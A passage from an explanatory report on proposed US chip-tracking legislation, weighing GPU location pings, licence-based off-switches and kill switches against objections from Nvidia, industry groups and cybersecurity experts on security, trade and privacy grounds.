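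Unique device keys force attackers to work on one chip at a time, but this may not be enough to deter them. The $1,100 in the example is only about 4% of the price of a $25,000 GPU. The attack's reliability could matter more than labour. If the attack destroyed one GPU in five, the losses would add $6,250 to the cost of each one that survived.

### Objections and supporters' replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, questioned whether location checks are feasible, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalled that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do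 this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's main public objection is to kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that hackers and hostile governments would exploit any built-in way to disable a chip. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device designed to let the authorities read messages. Researchers found flaws in that chip.

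This is a serious argument against Petrie's off-switches. Someone who stole the licensing key could unlock smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked the supply of licences could stop legal chips from working, perhaps in a hospital. The argument is much weaker against a ping, which only requires a GPU to sign a number.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the June text, which provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require them. This does not ban kill switches, though Commerce would need authority from elsewhere to require them.

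The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects to location checks themselves, warning that they would create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems that use them. The added risk depends on the design. A ping can use a key and a signing function that the GPU already has, but any new software that answers messages from the internet could contain a flaw. Thieves and foreign militaries would also value a central list of every advanced GPU's location. The June text directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops the later, stronger mechanisms.

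Foreign customers may object even if the technology is safe. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful Hopper GPU designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor but referred to American proposals for tracking chips, so the proposals alone had given it a reason for suspicion. Tom's Hardware mentions the same concerns in its report on Nvidia's location software.

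Supporters expect the opposite effect on trade. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without location checks, BIS has to choose between restricting exports broadly and accepting large-scale smuggling, whereas with them it could approve more sales and concentrate its inspectors on suspicious cases. This is plausible for countries that want American chips and have little to hide, but less so for buyers who fear American surveillance. The June text also allows Commerce to waive the requirements if they burden US competitiveness too much.

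These systems affect privacy differently. A ping reveals a chip's identity and its maximum distance from a landmark. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on workloads and errors, which could show Nvidia how busy a company is. Under the June text, Commerce could keep its own record of each exported chip's location and current user.

Every check can also get honest owners into trouble. If 99.9% of honest owners' GPUs passed a daily ping, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would still have about ten failures a day to explain. The June text allows for this by giving companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report a failure.

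A fault has worse consequences with licences, because a GPU stops working when its licence runs out. Regulators could issue longer licences to protect customers from an outage, but a smuggled GPU would then run for longer.
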